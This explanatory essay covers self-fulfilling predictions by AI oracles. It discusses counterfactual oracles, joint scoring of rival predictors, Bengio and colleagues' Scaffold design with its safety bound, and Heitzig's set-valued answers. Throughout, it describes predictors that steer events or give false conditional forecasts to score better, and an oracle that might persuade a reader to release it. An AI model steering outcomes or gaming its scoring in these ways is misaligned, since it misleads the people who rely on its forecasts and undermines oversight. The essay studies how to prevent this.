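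A predictive system might allow for its own influence so that its answer is correct, or it might choose the answer that makes the world easiest to predict. The first seems quite likely because it requires no goal beyond answering the question. If a capable system is trying to say what will happen and knows people will read its forecast of a bank run, it has to account for the forecast's effect on them or it will be wrong. The second requires something more, such as a learned aim of scoring well, and training on the past gives much less reason to expect that.

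A system can cause trouble without trying to steer events if several different answers would each prove accurate once given. Rubi and Johannes describe a system that doesn't recognise itself in its picture of the world but expects people to consult a machine exactly like it. To predict what will happen, it has to predict that machine's answer, which depends on that machine's prediction of another copy's answer, and so on. The reasoning may settle on a fixed point, an answer that stays accurate after people act on it, without anything having chosen that one over the others. Rubi and Johannes considered this worrying, but possibly safer than a system that picks a fixed point to serve an objective.

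Something similar can happen between different companies' systems. Suppose two newspapers each have an AI that accounts for the effect of the other newspaper's forecast on depositors, but not the effect of its own. If the second AI is going to publish 70%, the first will predict a 71.8% chance of a run. The second, allowing for that, will predict slightly more. The two can agree only at the fixed point, which here is 90%. Together, the forecasts make a run likely, even though neither AI accounted for its own influence.

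## Can the influence or the incentive be designed away?

A predictor is useful only if people read its answers, and readers may act on what they read. Designers have therefore mostly tried to remove the predictor's reward for using this influence, or its freedom to choose between answers that would each come true if given, rather than the influence itself.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

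Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which can earn a score only when nobody sees its answer. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a computer can check later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The system answers, and a random draw decides whether people will see the answer.
3. Usually they will. The system shuts down with a score of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
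4. Occasionally the draw erases the answer. Nobody reads it, and an automatic program waits for the result and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

The system does best by honestly predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, because it can score only in that case. People still read and act on most of its answers, so it still influences events, but it gains nothing from doing so. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the system was superintelligent and eager to escape its confinement. Even then, it would have no reason to talk a reader into releasing it, since its score would be zero whatever the reader did.

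The design has several limitations. The system learns only from the erased answers, and whoever asked those questions gets no answer. The automatic program must be able to check the result, and the system must not be able to tamper with it. "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors test the treatment even when the draw has erased the answer. People also must not respond to an erased answer by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might predict that they will, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

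Heitzig objects that the answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so anyone who reads it knows that its assumption is false. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation of 26 companies, the oracle's error on erased answers fell to zero during training, but its error on published answers did not. For one company that would earn 6 if no prediction were published, the oracle learned to predict 6, but a published prediction would have to be 10.5 to be correct.

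People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know how many people a hurricane would kill if nobody warned them. But to score such forecasts, somebody would occasionally have to hide one while a storm approached. An investor wants to know what a company will actually earn, and a forecast that assumes nobody reads it could be badly wrong about that.

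Armstrong and O'Rourke also described a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". This leaves little room for a manipulative message. But people always see the answer before the oracle receives its score, so it can still get a higher score by choosing an answer that makes itself true.

### Asking what would follow from each option

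People can ask what will happen if they do X, and ask the same about each alternative, instead of just asking what will happen. If a prediction affects an outcome only through what people do in response, it can't change the correct answer to a question that already specifies what they do. Climate projections, for example, predict what will happen if emissions follow a stated path. The predictions can still affect which option people choose, and people can normally check only the prediction for the option they chose.

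*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses an intensive care unit as its main example. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. The unit gives extra care to anyone whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. No single prediction can be correct, because a prediction above 70% lowers the chance to 20% and any other prediction leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. If a predictor were trained to find it, these patients would get only ordinary care and 90% of them would die.

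Suppose the unit instead asks two conditional questions, and the honest answers are 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. Given those answers, the unit would choose extra care. But the predictor gets a better expected score by answering 90% and, say, 95%. The unit then gives ordinary care, so nobody tests the false 95%. The predictor's expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the honest answers, because an event with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance.

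Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can keep a single predictor honest if the person asking always takes the option that looks best. In their example, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. A predictor that reports both chances honestly has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the person takes the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The predictor gains by understating the better option's chance of success because that option's result is harder to predict.

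There are two known ways around this result, and both have drawbacks. In 2011 Chen and colleagues showed that a predictor will be honest about every option if the person sometimes chooses at random and every option has some chance of being chosen. The hospital would then have to accept some chance of choosing care that it expected to kill the patient. Making that choice very rare would reduce the danger but require far more data. In 2020 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed letting the predictor pick the option and rewarding it in proportion to how good the result is. Someone would then have to assign a value to every outcome, and the predictor would be working towards a goal, which a prediction-only system was supposed to avoid.

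The options also have to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what they would order. If the predictor says the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, the diner may order something cheap there and make the prediction true. Adding dishes to the list solves this but makes the list much longer. Hudson proved that the diner could find the best option by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other, so a thousand options would need only about ten comparisons.

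Training the model only on past records would again remove the incentive to lie, but the records contain results only for the options people took. If no hospital had ever given these patients extra care, the model could be wrong about how that care would affect them, and nothing in the data would correct the mistake.

### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution is to put the same conditional questions to two predictors and score each on how much better it does than the other. If s₁ and s₂ are their ordinary scores for the option that the person takes, the first predictor receives s₁ − s₂ and the second receives s₂ − s₁. (With more than two predictors, each one's score is its own minus the average of the others.) For the hospital, the procedure would be:

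1. Each predictor gives a chance of death for each kind of care.
2. For each kind of care, the hospital uses the more favourable of the two predictions.
3. It gives the care that now looks best and waits for the result.
4. It scores both predictions for that kind of care and subtracts one score from the other.

A predictor gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because this helps its rival equally. Suppose both predictors falsely claim that extra care leads to a 95% chance of death. The hospital gives ordinary care, both predict the result equally well, and each scores zero. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives extra care. The honest predictor's expected squared error is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so it wins by 0.56. Understating the risk doesn't help either. A predictor that claimed only 5% of patients die with ordinary care would persuade the hospital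 to try it, and would then lose heavily when 90% died.

In an *equilibrium*, no predictor can do better by changing only its own answers. Hudson proved that if the predictors all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the person takes the best option and the predictions for that option are honest. Hudson also proved that no other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the same incentive by accident.

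Predictions for the rejected options are less reliable. A predictor's score doesn't suffer if it is somewhat wrong about care the hospital won't give. A large error is riskier, because a rival could then predict results good enough that the hospital tries that care, and score better by having the smaller error. Hudson considered a rule that always takes an option on which the predictors disagree. In theory this makes their predictions honest for every option, but in practice tiny random differences between them would decide the patient's treatment. Choosing at random among only the options the hospital finds acceptable would be more practical. The predictors would then have an incentive to be honest about all of these, and the hospital would never have to try a disastrous one.

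Hudson tested the scoring in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing each situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose options whose predicted outcomes it preferred. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the user's choice.

With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about the options the user chose, partly by steering the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Hudson tried two versions of joint scoring. One scored a model against an identical copy of itself, and the other randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different predictions. With either version, accuracy kept rising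 for the chosen options and across all eight, and the user's results kept improving. The differences from ordinary scoring were statistically significant.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer the user. Scoring a model against an identical copy reduced the steering about as well as removing the reward for influence, which is like training on past data. Using two slightly different predictions worked significantly better than removing the reward. Hudson could only guess why. The preprint, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), suggested that the user tried a wider range of options during training. The published version suggested that when two predictions about an option differ, the more accurate predictor gains if that option is chosen, which helps training move the models away from bad behavior they have already learned.

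The main weakness is that the method assumes the predictors have the same information. If one company's model has better information than its rival about surgery but not about drugs, its expected margin over the rival is larger when the hospital chooses surgery, which again creates an incentive to steer the hospital toward surgery. Hudson replies that this matters less when both predictions come from one model, and that small differences between them did not lead to dishonesty in the experiments. That is a reasonable answer for two copies of a model, but not for competing companies. Hudson also notes that nobody has yet shown that the method works on real data.

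### Training on a fixed record

Bengio and colleagues try to keep any reward for influence out of training in the first place. Their design has two parts, a Predictor that estimates probabilities and an outer program, which they call a Scaffold, that decides what to publish. The main steps are:

1. **Fix the data.** Developers collect records before training begins. Most of what people have written enters as "this person claimed X", so that the Predictor has to work out whether X is true instead of learning to imitate the claim.
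2. **Train towards one target.** The target is the set of probabilities that follow from the data and some broad starting assumptions. The developers don't reward the Predictor, or choose between saved versions of it, because of what happens when people read its answers.
3. **Treat published predictions as interventions.** The Predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is a bank run if the system publishes 60%?"
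4. **Let the outer program choose.** It looks for a number that the Predictor would still give after allowing for the effect of publishing it. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can publish the number that comes closest.
5. **Withhold dangerous answers.** If publishing would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with saying nothing, the outer program publishes nothing.

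The third step stops the Predictor from treating its own output as evidence. If a respected analyst announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, people reasonably infer that the analyst has seen something alarming in the accounts. The Predictor instead treats its output as an *intervention*, as if somebody had typed in the 90% by hand. The number then provides no evidence about the accounts and can change only what happens next. The Predictor can therefore forecast how depositors would react to any number, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one reaction over another.

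The formal version of this idea is *consequence-invariance*. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely beforehand, and swapping them would leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. Training must then treat a predictor exactly as it would treat the same predictor with those futures swapped. Training that favoured predictors that brought about one future over the other would fail this test.

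In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each turn. The published chance of an upward move becomes the true chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number without ever being wrong. It could bring the number to about 10 and hold it there by publishing 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it must match any pull towards 10 on one side of zero with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still hold the number near zero, since equal pulls towards zero from both sides meet that requirement.

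This design removes the incentive from training but not the influence, and it moves the choice between self-fulfilling answers to the outer program. It also loses a good deal of useful feedback, because developers can't use the results of the Predictor's published forecasts to correct it during a training run. They may add those results to a larger set of records for a later run, in the same form as any other observation. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding examples to the data by creating small practice cases in which predictions affect outcomes. Developers would also have to convert the data and train the Predictor from scratch, because it can't start from an existing language model.

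Such a system doesn't exist yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that researchers in Montreal were building one to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio had launched the organisation LawZero there in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set threshold even with the outer program checking its answers. The limit is

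chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group possible Predictors by how far they are from the training target and find the share of dangerous ones in each group before training begins. R is the largest of these shares. C is the most that training can multiply the share in any group. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that by a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. (Those figures are invented.)

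The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. They also assume that the starting assumptions and data are neutral, and that a Predictor that matched its target exactly would be safe throughout the period of use.

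Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors might be with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor checks for safety. Suppose serious harm to 100 users would require the Predictor to miss the danger in 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But one misunderstanding could cause all these mistakes. A Predictor that didn't recognise a certain kind of emotional dependence might miss it in every conversation. As Bengio and colleagues say, their theorem doesn't assume independence, but applying it then requires the actual value of R. They accept that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testing could show that R is too large, by finding many dangerous Predictors, but it couldn't by itself show that R is small.

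The bound doesn't cover the dangers of mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people misusing an honest Predictor, or users trying to trick it. It also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors that affect one another, like the two newspapers' AIs in the previous section.

A single bank run doesn't fit the argument well either. The run requires no errors, coordinated or otherwise, because an honest forecast of 90% can still cause it. Whether the bank survives depends on which honest forecast the outer program publishes.

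Training rules also can't control what happens in the market. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering without anyone intending it. If customers keep only the forecasting service with the best record, they are selecting predictors by live results, even if every company follows the training rules. This selection would probably be slow for rare events, as it would be inside a single company.

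### Answering with a range

Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A rule fixed in advance would determine the set, so the oracle would not choose between self-fulfilling answers.

His example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if the oracle announced them. The 80% forecast is unstable, because repeatedly correcting a forecast slightly below it would lead to 10%, and correcting one slightly above it would lead to 90%. If the oracle gives no answer, the startup has a 40% chance of success.

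More than one answer would satisfy a rule requiring the oracle to report a set that contains the true chance after people have read the report. A set containing only 10% and a set containing only 90% would both qualify, so the oracle would still have to choose. The range from 0 to 100% would always qualify too, but it would give the founder no information.

Heitzig's rule is stricter. Readers may believe only part of the set, and whichever part they believe, the resulting chance must still lie within it. Every number in the set must also be the result of some such reading. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets both conditions, which one can build up from nothing:

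1. If readers learn nothing from the answer, the chance is 40%, so the set must include 40%.
2. If they settle on 40%, the chance becomes about 31%, so the set must include that too.
3. If they settle on 31%, it becomes about 23%, then 17%, then 14%, and so on towards 10%.
4. Readers may also believe several of these numbers at once, which adds further numbers between 10% and 40%.

The process starts below the tipping point, so it never reaches 80% or 90%. In Heitzig's calculation, the least answer covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered points up to 40%. If the oracle may report only an unbroken interval, the answer is 10% to 40%. If the startup's chance without an answer had been 85%, the interval would have been 85% to 90%.

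Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version, which must include the 40% and all three self-fulfilling answers from the beginning. For the startup, this gives the interval from 10% to 90%. He regards choosing between the two versions as a real decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-fulfilling answers alike.

That decision affects the founder. Heitzig supplies a formula for how she and her investors react to a range, in which uncertainty pulls the result back towards 40%. The formula gives these results:

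| What the oracle publishes | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% |
| The least answer, as an interval (10% to 40%) | 22% |
| The even-handed answer (10% to 90%) | 41% |

Both ranges are correct, since each contains the chance that results from it. But the least answer almost halves her chance of success compared with giving no answer, while the even-handed one leaves it nearly unchanged. So whoever picks the rule can favour a result, even though the oracle can't. Heitzig could fairly reply that people would pick one rule for all questions, before knowing which founders it would help. Such a rule is much harder to exploit than one chosen separately for each question, provided nobody changes it later.

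The other drawback is a loss of precision. A founder who hears "between 10% and 90%" learns that her prospects depend heavily on what people believe about them, but she may feel that she has learned nothing. When publishing the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set shrinks to a single number, so the oracle is vague only about questions where its answer can change the outcome.

A harder practical problem is that the oracle has to predict how people would react to many answers it will never publish. As with the conditional questions, only its prediction for the published answer gets tested. Heitzig lists this among the unsolved problems.

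He presents the method as an addition to Bengio and colleagues' design. Their Predictor could estimate how people would react to each possible set, and their outer program could then apply his rule. The rule would replace the judgement they now require when several answers are self-consistent, but the outer program would have to publish a range instead of one number.

### Who chooses among answers that would come true?

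Consequence-invariant training and set-valued answers are both designed to leave the influence in place. The founder consults an oracle to decide whether to keep going, so an answer that couldn't affect her decision would be useless. But when several answers would each come true if given, somebody has to choose one of them or a rule for combining them.

All the candidate predictions are honest, so honesty can't settle the choice between them. Accuracy doesn't help much more. Two surveys of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), note that a self-consistent prediction can still score poorly. Choosing the self-consistent prediction with the best score would avoid the worst cases, but predictions of 10% and 90% score equally well for the startup, as they did for the bank, even though the founder would clearly prefer one of them.

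Bengio and colleagues suggest that the outer program could select the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. In the bank example, it would publish 10% instead of 90%, and hardly anyone would object. But the designers have to specify what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question about values. They add that a definition robust enough to withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Their proposal can work with a less robust definition, because it uses the definition only to check and choose answers, not as the Predictor's goal.

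The standard is much harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that whichever candidate is forecast to win a close election probably will. Each side may think the other's victory would do more harm, and whoever wrote the criteria could decide the election with an honest forecast. The outer program could publish nothing, but that isn't always neutral either. Bengio and colleagues measure harm relative to saying nothing, and accept that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

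The person who asks the question could choose the forecast instead. The founder would pick 90%, and her investors could hardly complain that the forecast was false. But their money is limited, and a rival founder might have received it if the oracle had published 10%. Written criteria and an audit would at least let the rival find out why the oracle had published 90%. Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the designers would still decide what harm the system should avoid and how much risk of it to accept, and neither founder would necessarily have a say.
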